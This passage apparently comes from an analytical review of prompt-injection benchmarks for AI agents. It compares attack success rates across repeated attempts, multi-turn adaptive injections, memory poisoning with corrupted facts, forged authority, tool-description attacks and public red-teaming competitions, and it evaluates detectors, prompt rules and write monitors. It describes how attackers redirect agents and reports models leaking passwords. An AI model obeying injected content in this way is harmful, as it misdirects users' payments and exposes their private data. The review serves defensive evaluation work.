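| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 35 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 48 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 85 |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 108 |

In a one-round test, all three models would have looked almost perfectly safe. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

Repetition alone could produce a rise of this size. The attackers won 0.3% of battles in the first round. At that rate, they would win at most 4.7% within 15 rounds, well below the actual 11.4%. But the first-round rate is based on only three successes, too few to estimate the chance per attempt precisely. If the true chance was 0.8%, repetition could account for the whole 11.4%, and the attackers were a little unlucky in the first round.

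The attackers won 3 battles in round 1 and 32 in rounds 2 and 3. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, round 1 would have the most successes, because no battle has ended by then. The first attempts therefore seem to have been weaker than the later ones, either because the attackers learned from the first response or because they started cautiously.

One scenario accounts for 30 of the 108 successes. In it, the defender drafts replies to support tickets and loses if a certain referral code appears in any draft, even a reply to the attacker's own ticket. Without this scenario, the attack success rate after 15 rounds is 5.7% for Opus and GPT-5.4 and 14.7% for Gemini.

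The choice of attacker matters about as much as the choice of defender. Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. Jain and colleagues note that an attacking model may refuse to write some attacks, so a low ASR can reflect these refusals as well as the defender's strength.

They also found that the three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. They counted two inputs as distinct unless the text was identical, and no two attackers ever wrote the same one, so this ratio does not show that each attacker finds weaknesses the others miss. The gain is smaller when measured in scenarios. Against Opus, the best single attacker succeeded in 7 scenarios, and so did all three together. The total rose from 8 to 9 against GPT-5.4 and from 9 to 12 against Gemini, even though the three attackers together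 had three times as many battles.

The software around the model also affects the ASR. In a separate competition, teams built attacking and defending harnesses around one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and each battle lasted up to ten rounds. Without the two defending harnesses that often crashed, the ASR ranged from 8.5% to 32.2% across the defending harnesses. Across the attacking harnesses, it varied by about 23 percentage points.

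### Does the attacker learn?

To test whether attackers learn from earlier attempts, Jain and colleagues compared two groups on three scenarios. One group could see its earlier attempts, the defender's responses and the scorer's feedback. The other saw none of this but still had 15 attempts. The attackers with a history won 13 of 36 battles, while those without one won none of 36.

The difference between 13 successes and 0 is very unlikely to be chance, even though the samples are small. In two of the 13, the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is hardly a failure, but 11 against 0 is still a clear result. Most of the successes came from Opus, which won 11 of its 18 battles with a history, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

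An attacker without a history can't see what it has already tried, so it may write much the same attack 15 times, which is less likely to succeed than 15 independent attempts. Some of the benefit of a history may therefore come from avoiding repeats rather than from studying the defender's responses. A third group of attackers that saw their own attempts but not the responses would have shown how much each contributes.

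The attacker in this benchmark also sees more than an outsider normally would. Hallam's attacker might be able to tell that someone had visited the page and would know whether any money arrived, but wouldn't see why the agent ignored the false account number. An attacker who knows which model the firm uses could get around this by practising on a private copy of the agent and putting only the successful attack online.

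Jain and colleagues' replay experiment gives some idea of how well this would work. They took the attacker's inputs from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence, unchanged, three times to each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model that had originally lost and in 11.8% against the other two. Real attackers would probably do worse than 67%, because the replay kept the scenario the same and they can't copy the firm's system prompt or the user's exact request.

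Attack sequences transferred much better from GPT-5.4 to Gemini than from Gemini to GPT-5.4. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as Gemini's own sequences did. Sequences that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 trials. A benchmark that collects its attacks by testing a weak model could therefore make a stronger model look safer than it would be against an attacker who practised on it.

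### When the agent remembers the attempts

In the results so far, only the attacker had a memory. Jain and colleagues also let the defender keep the conversation, including the earlier attacks and its own responses. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. Opus was always the attacker, and each condition had 54 battles, split evenly between three scenarios. The table shows how many battles the attacker won.

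| Defender's job | Defender starts afresh | Defender keeps the conversation | Defender keeps it, attacker told to use the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| List actions from a meeting transcript | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Help with code without revealing a password | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Decide whether to accept a conference paper | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Total | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

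Of the 14 battles that the defender's memory saved, 12 were in the meeting scenario, where the attacker controls part of a transcript and tries to get an account number into the list of actions. An agent with memory sees successive versions of the same meeting, each with an attempt to insert the same account number, which gives it a reason for suspicion that an agent starting afresh doesn't have. In the other two scenarios, memory made little or no difference.

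A longer conversation did not help the attacker in this experiment, although security researchers usually worry that it will, as in Crescendo. Even with instructions written for a continuing dialogue, Opus won fewer battles than it did against a defender that forgot everything. But the experiment included only one set of such instructions, so better ones might succeed more often.

This protection depends on the agent still having access to the earlier attempts. If the firm's agent reads a new version of Hallam's page in a new session every week, it can't detect that the account number keeps changing unless it has saved the old one. So although an agent's memory can store a successful attack, it can also help expose repeated ones.

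### Ordinary work before a harmful request

A longer conversation may also make an agent safer when the earlier turns are harmless. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave agents up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank balance or listing files, before a harmful one. The harmful request came from the user, so the experiment measures whether an agent refuses to misuse its tools for a user, not whether it resists injected content.

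The researchers wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 simulated environments and tested each at eight points in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent had done or intended to do something harmful. The table shows the share of requests each model handled safely.

| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
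| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

All seven models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start, and the models that started least safe improved most. For the two Llama models, much of the improvement came from the first task.

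Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the earlier conversation to see what caused the change. Safety still rose when they kept the user's ordinary requests but swapped the agent's responses for a short agreeable sentence, unrelated text or nothing. They suspect that a series of ordinary tasks puts the model into its role as an agent more fully than the system prompt alone does.

Some of the extra safety in these altered versions may come from inaction. When agreeable sentences replaced the agent's real work in the history, several models became worse at using tools. Qwen3 30B's score on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, dropped from 88% to 65%. When the history contained the agent's real responses, scores on two such tests changed by between −4 and +8 points, so inaction probably doesn't explain the main result.

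All seven models are open-weight, and most are small. Sun and colleagues left out closed models because of cost and because some providers block harmful requests before they reach the model. The strongest model they tested gained only 9 points, and a frontier model with little room to improve might gain less.

Benchmarks that put every threat at the start of a conversation, as AgentDojo does, may therefore overstate how often agents misbehave later on, but it's uncertain whether this applies to injected content. An agent can refuse a harmful request if it recognises the harm. In the Hallam case, the user's request is harmless and the false account number looks like any other, so being more alert to harmful requests wouldn't obviously help. The content of the extra conversation also seems to matter more than its length. In Li and colleagues' experiments, many further requests weakened the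 influence of corrupted facts in the conversation, while just mentioning a deadline strengthened the influence of old instructions.

### Several injections during one task

In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, each attempt is a complete attack. An attacker can also split one attack into parts and place them where the agent will find them one after another. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 test cases for such attacks, set in 28 simulated environments. The attacker is either a malicious user who talks to the agent or someone who controls content that the agent reads.

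The attack uses language models in three roles. A planner works out a strategy for achieving the harmful goal. An attacker writes the text and revises it based on how the agent reacts. A judge decides whether the goal has been met, which determines whether the attack continues. GPT-5.1 is both planner and judge, and the attacker is a small Qwen model with its safety training removed so that it won't refuse.

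Jiang and colleagues compared a long attack with a short one using a type they call task injection. The attacker wants the agent to do something harmful alongside the user's task, such as sending an email while it adds an event to a calendar. A sudden command to send the email would look out of place, so the planner adds a step in between, such as searching the inbox, that makes the email seem a natural part of the work. The long attack spreads these steps over up to five injections. The short attack is a standard AgentDojo message, which tells the agent to do the attacker's task first.

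| Model | One fixed message | Several adaptive injections | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The fixed message rarely works against GPT-5.1, but the longer attack succeeds in about a fifth of cases. The percentages all fit a total of 144 cases, which would mean that successful attacks rose from 3 to 31 against GPT-5.1 but only from 59 to 62 against Gemini. Neither version worked against Claude, although other kinds of attack in the same benchmark did.

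Repetition can't explain GPT-5.1's result, because five independent tries with a 2.08% chance each would succeed at most 10% of the time. But the longer attack also differs from the fixed message in having new wording, a plausible link to the user's task, and an attacker who adapts to the agent. A single well-written injection might have done just as well, and other researchers had already found that the standard AgentDojo attacks are weak against recent models. A fairer baseline would give the same attacking system only one injection.

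Jiang and colleagues varied the number of injections and found that the attack success rate rose with it. Task injection succeeded about 80% of the time against GPT-4o with five injections, and levelled off at about 90% against Qwen-3 after three. Extra rounds of polishing the text helped less, so they conclude that the number of turns matters more. The design partly explains this result, because an attack that needs three steps can't succeed before the agent has received the third, however well the attacker writes the first.

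### What large public competitions add

Human attackers may find approaches that an LLM doesn't. The largest public test was a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every agent to break its rules in every type of harmful behaviour tested.

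The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of the attempts, but the average attack success rate (ASR) in the paper is 12.7%. The paper's figure is higher because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session. The ASR was 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% when the participant talked to the agent directly, which suggests that indirect injection is easier. However, the participants chose their own targets and methods, and the scenarios differed, so the comparison isn't controlled.

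The organisers then built a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), from 4,700 of the successful attacks. Models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most models failed on nearly all behaviours when tested with ten. These rates are much higher than the competition's own because ART leaves out the millions of failed attempts. They represent an attacker who starts with a collection of attacks that have already worked.

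The organisers also reused attacks across models. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, much as GPT-5.4's attacks worked on Gemini in the replay experiment.

A second competition covered only indirect injection and also required attackers to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, says that these rates cover all attempts. The 27.1% from 2025 counts sessions and comes from a different task, so the lower rates are not evidence that agents became many times safer.

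### Scores after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers now publish the ASR for different numbers of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 4.7% after one attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In the second competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. The benchmark uses very strong attacks, while the competition counted every attempt participants made.

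VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark for several models after 1 and 15 attempts, and the Japanese site TechFeed gives more of the single-attempt figures. The last column of the table shows the ceiling calculated with the formula from the ASR after one attempt.

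| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts | Ceiling for repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
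| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Every result is below its ceiling, and the gap is widest when there are many attempts. If all cases were alike, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt against Opus 4.5 would break nearly every case within 100 attempts, but 37% of cases withstood all 100. The successes must have been concentrated in the easier cases. A reader therefore can't calculate the ASR after 100 attempts from the ASR after one, and needs to see both.

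The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. The 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6 is for an agent using a graphical interface without extra safeguards. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

A test that gives the attacker many attempts may still report the success rate of individual attempts. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment of a browser test. For Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, it reported an ASR of 1.4%, the share of individual attacks that worked. If every environment were equally hard and the attempts independent, that rate would mean the attacker got through in about three-quarters of the environments within 100 attempts. The same rate could also come from successes in only a few weak environments, in which case the share of environments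 breached could be close to 1.4%.

TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 widely effective attacks. It replaced ART because Claude models had nearly saturated that test. If the 15 attempts simply come from this collection, the score measures resistance to a varied set of known attacks, and the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark, and its own models did best on it in July 2026.

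Gray Swan has since begun publishing results itself. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests and controls the findings, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers. In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest ASR within 15 attacks, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

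Developers differ in how much they disclose. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several models from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on ART, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since said that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. Such an attacker does much of its learning before the test begins, so one attempt by GPT-Red could be harder to resist than 15 attempts from a fixed collection of attacks.

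## How do the chosen attack strategies and harm types shape the conclusion?

An attack success rate depends on what the attacks try to make the agent do. A benchmark that plants commands and one that plants false facts can rank the same models differently, even if both give the attacker the same number of attempts. Benchmarks that count different kinds of harm can also rank models differently.

### What each strategy requires of the agent

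Suppose Hallam's page plants an instruction to email the firm's bank statements to an outside address the next time the agent pays a bill. On Thursday the user asks only for a payment, so the email is an extra action. The agent can notice this, and a monitoring program can detect it by comparing the agent's tool calls with the user's request.

A missing-information attack also ends in an action the user didn't request, but it can't finish until the user supplies the missing details. This gives the user a chance to question why an agent buying paper needs a savings account number. If the user does answer, the details are genuine, so checking their accuracy won't expose the attack. Li and colleagues point out that supplying the details doesn't authorise the harmful action.

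When an attacker corrupts a fact, the agent takes no extra action. The user asks it to pay Hallam, it calls the payment tool, and only the account number is wrong. A monitor that checks only which tool the agent calls will miss this. It would also have to check the number against a source the attacker couldn't have changed.

In the benchmark's private-data cases, agents called the tool for sharing or sending data in 95.2% of runs when the conversation history contained a corrupted fact. The user had asked them to share or send data, so a run without an attack would normally contain the same call. When the history contained a stored instruction, they called the tool in only 27.6% of runs, and 106 of those 120 calls were part of a successful attack.

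### Why corrupted facts have the highest success rate

Attacks that corrupted facts succeeded in 56.1% of runs with a later trigger, compared with about 32% for each of the other two strategies. Some of this difference probably comes from how Li and colleagues chose their cases. They had a language model score each tool on how likely an agent is to look up missing details in memory and how much damage a wrong value could do. They then kept only scenarios where the later request naturally led an agent to consult its memory and call the intended tool. The paper describes no equivalent screening for planted instructions.

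This is a sensible way to test how a wrong saved value affects an agent that needs it. But real users often name the account or attach the invoice, so the agent doesn't need the saved value. We therefore shouldn't expect the 56.1% rate across ordinary payment requests.

The agents also had standing instructions to call tools without asking the user about parameters or other details. Agents that had a tool for questioning the user were also told to use it when they needed information. An agent with more freedom might have asked whether the saved account was still correct, the obvious protection against a corrupted fact. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a similar push to act without asking questions, but they also reported how it behaved without the push. Li and colleagues don't make that comparison, so we can't tell how much the instruction not to ask contributed to the lead.

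### How the user words the later request

Besides deadlines and stress, Li and colleagues tested two other kinds of innocent detail in the user's later request. In one example, the user asks who owns a phone number. Other versions add that the answer is needed before 5pm, that the user is a bit stressed, or that the information is for the Austin office's records. The table gives the success rates for instructions stored in conversation history, with 50 cases for each kind of detail.

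| Added to the request | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the trigger is the tool call) | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| A deadline | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| A mention of stress | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| A place or keyword | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Two cues together | 78.0% | 72.0% |

Naming an office also raised the rate by 52 to 60 percentage points, so urgency doesn't seem to explain all of the increases. Perhaps almost any extra sentence would have an effect, but the experiment didn't test this by including a deliberately irrelevant one.

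The wording of the request can also change which strategy looks most dangerous. In the main test on Qwen3.5-Plus, corrupted facts in conversation history succeeded in 62.7% of cases and stored instructions in 13.0%. When the request included a deadline, stored instructions succeeded in 88.0%. Corrupted facts might also become more effective with such additions to the request, but the researchers didn't test this. For this model and this kind of storage, the finding that corrupted facts work best applies only to requests worded like those in the main test.

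### Two models with almost the same total

Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test in OpenCode, an agent framework used outside research. In this test, the tools actually read and write files, query a database, fetch web pages and send data to a local test server. Two models each faced 50 tasks per strategy, spread over conversation history, memory and skills.

| Model | Stored instruction | Missing information | Corrupted fact | Overall |
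|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 46.0% | 14.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 26.0% | 74.0% | 39.3% |

The two models look equally safe by their overall rates, but Qwen carried out stored instructions in 23 cases and DeepSeek in 9, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek did worse on the other two strategies, but with only 50 tasks each, chance could explain those margins. A developer whose agent rarely uses saved values would have reason to prefer DeepSeek.

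### Five kinds of attack in AgentLAB

The overall scores in AgentLAB, the benchmark of long adaptive attacks by Jiang and colleagues, combine five kinds of attack that differ even more. Two of them assume a malicious user:

- **Intent hijacking.** The user talks the agent into a harmful task over several turns.
- **Tool chaining.** The user splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

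In the other three, the attacker controls content that the agent reads:

- **Objective drifting.** The content gradually changes the agent's priorities, for example from low prices to premium brands.
- **Task injection.** The content leads the agent to do a harmful task alongside the user's.
- **Memory poisoning.** The content plants false user preferences, which later make a risky request seem acceptable.

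In the table, which gives success rates in percent, the last two columns are plain averages of the rates for each kind of attack.

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning | All five | Last three only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 | 81.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 74.1 |
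| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 | 60.2 | 48.8 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 | 28.9 | 14.7 |

Claude's rates range from 0.0% for task injection to 73.3% for tool chaining. Without the two attacks that need a malicious user, its average falls from 28.9% to 14.7%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who trusts the agent's users but not the web pages it reads.

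The paper reports an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the model's five rates average 60.2%. The other five models' overall rates match their plain averages, so the 69.9% is probably a mistake. At 69.9%, GPT-5.1 ranks as more vulnerable than Llama-3.1, but it would rank as less vulnerable at 60.2%.

Leaving out the malicious-user attacks doesn't change the models' ranking, but the ranking varies a lot from one attack to another. GPT-5.1 is far more vulnerable than Gemini to objective drifting (73.7% against 15.8%) but less vulnerable to task injection and memory poisoning.

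These columns don't show which kind of attack is inherently strongest, partly because the attacker gets up to 20 turns for tool chaining but only five for task injection. Successful tool-chaining attacks on Qwen-3 took 8.5 turns on average, so a five-turn limit would have stopped many of them.

AgentLAB also tests a different kind of memory poisoning from Li and colleagues' benchmark. The later request in their benchmark is harmless, while AgentLAB's is one that the agent would normally refuse or handle more carefully. In one example, the user asks the agent to post every line of a text file publicly, and one line contains a social security number. The planted memories suggest that the user routinely does this sort of thing. Claude's 38.8% therefore measures how often false precedents weaken its caution, not whether it would pay the wrong account in the Hallam case.

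The harms vary too. In a demonstration of objective drifting, the user wanted a cheap T-shirt, but the agent paid $49.99 instead of $13.71. A successful tool-chaining attack can lead the agent to distribute dangerous instructions. Each counts as one success in its column, and the average weights all columns equally.

### Do the strategies cause the same harm?

The mix of harms could also distort the comparison between strategies in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows how many base cases they wrote for each harm. "Private data" combines their three categories for leaks of personal, financial and other sensitive information.

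| Harm | Stored instruction | Missing information | Corrupted fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | 46 | 46 | 32 |
| Account or system compromise | 34 | 34 | 80 |
| Physical harm | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Private data | 62 | 64 | 24 |
| Total | 162 | 162 | 150 |

Account and system compromise makes up more than half of the corrupted-fact cases but only about a fifth of the other cases. If agents change account settings more readily than they send out private data, corrupted-fact attacks could succeed more often even if the strategy itself were no more effective.

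The paper's separate results for private data allow a partial check. Averaged over conversation history, memory and skills, the later attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Strategy | Private data | All other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Missing information | 26.1% | 36.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 56.9% | 55.9% |

Corrupted facts lead by more than 19 points in both columns, so the mix of harms doesn't explain their advantage. The mix affects the other strategies more. Missing-information attacks would have a success rate about 10 points lower on a benchmark containing only data theft than on one without it.

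This check isn't conclusive, since only 24 corrupted-fact cases involve private data. The cases also differ in how the data gets out. Most stored instructions tell the agent to send an email the user never requested, while a corrupted fact typically changes the recipient of something the user wanted to send. A stricter comparison would test all three strategies on the same harmful outcome.

### Leaked passwords and forged authority

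Similar totals can also hide differences between harms. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 25 of 315 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 30, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But in a scenario where a coding assistant has to keep a previous user's password secret, Opus lost 9 of 15 battles and GPT-5.4 lost only one. GPT-5.4 lost more often when drafting replies to support tickets (13 losses versus 8 for Opus) and reviewing code (7 versus 3).

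Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 53 battles in total. Only one was in the password scenario, where GPT-5.4 also lost one. Gemini was weak against forged authority. When it had to decide whether to accept a conference paper, the attacker could write a rebuttal containing a false update to a reviewer's score. Gemini lost 8 of these 15 battles, and the other two models lost none.

The researchers repeated both scenarios with 60 new battles for each defender:

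| Defender | Battles lost, password | Battles lost, forged authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

The difference between Opus and Gemini is therefore not due to chance in small samples. In one battle, Opus refused to give the attacker the password, then included it in an explanation of how to encode a connection string.

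Only the paper scenario is among the eleven that test indirect injection. In those eleven, Opus lost 6.7% of its battles in the original test, GPT-5.4 12.7% and Gemini 24.2%. In the other ten, the rates were 9.3%, 6.0% and 8.7%, respectively. Gemini's poor total thus comes from the indirect-injection scenarios, because it did about as well as the other two models in the rest.

The choice of attacking model can hide a weakness in a given scenario. GPT-5.4 won none of its 60 battles as the attacker in the repeated paper scenario, including 20 against Gemini. Opus won 11 of 20 against Gemini, and Gemini won 15 of 20 against itself. A benchmark that used only GPT-5.4 to write attacks would have given Gemini a perfect score in this scenario. But in another scenario with forged authority, set in a game shop, GPT-5.4 won all five of its battles against Gemini, and Opus won none.

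Leak results also depend on the scoring rule. Jain and colleagues rescored the main test under a broader rule that counts protected text anywhere in the output, even inside a refusal. Opus's losses rose from 25 to 48 and GPT-5.4's from 30 to 34, which reverses their order. For Opus, 21 of the 23 additional losses came from two scenarios about confidential information. In some of the additional losses, the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, which may break the scenario's rules but reveals nothing new.

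### Tool outputs and tool descriptions

Attack text can also reach an agent by more than one route. Most of the benchmarks so far put it in a tool's output, such as a fetched web page. An attacker who supplies a tool can instead put it in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding which tools to use. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared these two attack surfaces on 13 models, using AgentDojo's tasks and identical attack text.

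Moving the attacks from tool outputs to descriptions greatly changed the results for some models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash had an average success rate of 8.8% in tool outputs and 74.6% in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. GPT-5.4 carried out none of 403 attacks in tool outputs, but attacks in descriptions had an average success rate of 29.4%.

The 13 models form 78 pairs. In 35 of them (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%), the model that looked safer on tool outputs looked less safe on descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, which is within that interval, so the ranking for tool outputs is almost no help in predicting the ranking for descriptions.

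Sakib and colleagues calculated how far a test of tool outputs alone understates the attack success rate on each model's worse surface. The mean is 9.1 percentage points, but the median is only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the total. The results therefore don't show a large hidden weakness in most models. Those two were also the only models with an attack success rate below 10% for tool outputs, so the usual test most understated the risk for the models that looked safest in it.

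Part of the difference may come from exposure to the attack. The model sees a tool's description from the start, but sees the tool's output only after the agent calls it. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect with stores that load automatically. But exposure can't explain the results for models such as GPT-4.1, which resisted the text in the description and obeyed it in the output.

A developer can partly predict which surface is riskier for a given model. When Sakib and colleagues chose the riskier surface from results in three of AgentDojo's four applications, the choice was right for the fourth in 76.9% of cases. The uncertainty is large (59.6% to 92.3%) because they tested only 13 models. The differences between models depended more on the attacker's goal than on the surface. The study used one main attack wording and tested only single interactions.

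Reversed pairs can be counted in the same way for Li and colleagues' stored attacks, with conversation history and skills in place of the two surfaces. For stored instructions, 12 of the 21 pairs formed by their seven models reverse between conversation history and skills, and one more is tied in conversation history. For corrupted facts, only 7 reverse. A ranking based on corrupted facts therefore seems to carry over better between the two stores than one based on stored instructions, although seven models are few and the wording of the attacks changes along with the store.

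## Do defences that work within one interaction also work across sessions?

In the Hallam case, a developer could add defences at several points. Before Monday's request, they could add rules to the agent's prompt. When the doctored page arrives, a second model could check it for signs of an attack, and another check could examine the agent's note before it enters memory. On Thursday, before any money moves, a program could compare the account number with a source the attacker can't edit.

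| Defence | What it works on | When it acts | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or reminders | The agent's prompt | Whenever the model runs | Li, Jiang, Jain and their colleagues |
| Detector | Text that comes from outside | Before the agent uses it | Li, Jiang, Dash and their colleagues |
| Write check | A proposed note or change to a skill | Before the agent saves it | Li and colleagues, Gao and colleagues |
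| Action check | A tool call and the values in it | Before the call runs | None of these five teams |

A detector that checks only Thursday's tool results will miss a false number stored earlier, but if it was also running on Monday, it could have caught the page then. To stop a stored attack this way, the detector has to flag text that won't do any harm until a later request, and it may have only one chance to do so.

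### Three defences against sleeper attacks

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four of their models, with 450 cases per model. They split the cases equally among all combinations of attack strategy and storage location.

The simplest defence adds six rules to the prompt, including instructions to treat the current request as the main guide, to remember that saved notes and skills may be invalid, and to save information only when the user clearly wants this. The second uses Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to read each tool result together with the user's request. If it classifies the result as unsafe, it attaches a warning, but the agent still sees the text. The third uses AgentDoG1.5-4B to monitor tool results and check every proposed change to memory or skills, blocking changes it classifies as unsafe.

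The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Defence | All four models | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 14.7 | 36.9 |
| Prompt rules | 21.4 | 20.2 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| Guard on tool results | 19.8 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 9.8 | 30.7 |
| Monitor that also checks writes | 16.4 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 11.3 | 22.2 |

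Even the best defence cut the attacks' success rate by only about half. The effect of the prompt rules varied most between models. They cut the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 by more than half, but against Qwen3.5-Plus they prevented only about 12 of the 166 attacks that succeeded without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The monitor's lead over the guard may come from its write checks, from the different model it uses to judge the text, or both. Testing the monitor with its write checks switched off would have separated the two effects. The write checks can't help in the one-third of cases where the attack stays in the conversation history, because the agent doesn't write anything then.

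The guard's instructions tell it not to flag a tool result merely because it contains account numbers, addresses or similar details. Without this instruction, it would probably interrupt a lot of ordinary work. But the false number on Hallam's page is this kind of detail, so the guard probably does worse on corrupted facts than on stored instructions. We can't confirm this from the published rates, because they combine all three strategies.

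All 450 cases use stored attacks, so the experiment shows that the defences help against these, but not whether they help less than they would against direct attacks. Li and colleagues also report only ASRs for the defended agents, which don't measure whether the defences make the agents less useful. A rule against saving things unasked could stop an agent from saving useful preferences, and a monitor could block a legitimate note.

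### Do one-shot defences fail against long attacks?

Jiang and colleagues conclude from AgentLAB that defences designed for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. They tested two defences against each of their five kinds of attack.

The defence against malicious users was either a safety reminder in the system prompt or Llama Guard, which screened for adversarial prompts. The defence against attacks through outside content was either to repeat the user's request at every round or to use a detector based on DeBERTa, a small language model, to find malicious instructions in the data that tools return. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six models.

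| Attack | No defence | Reminder or repeated request | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking (malicious user) | 56.4 | 23.8 | 53.5 |
| Tool chaining (malicious user) | 90.8 | 72.5 | 54.0 |
| Objective drifting | 55.6 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
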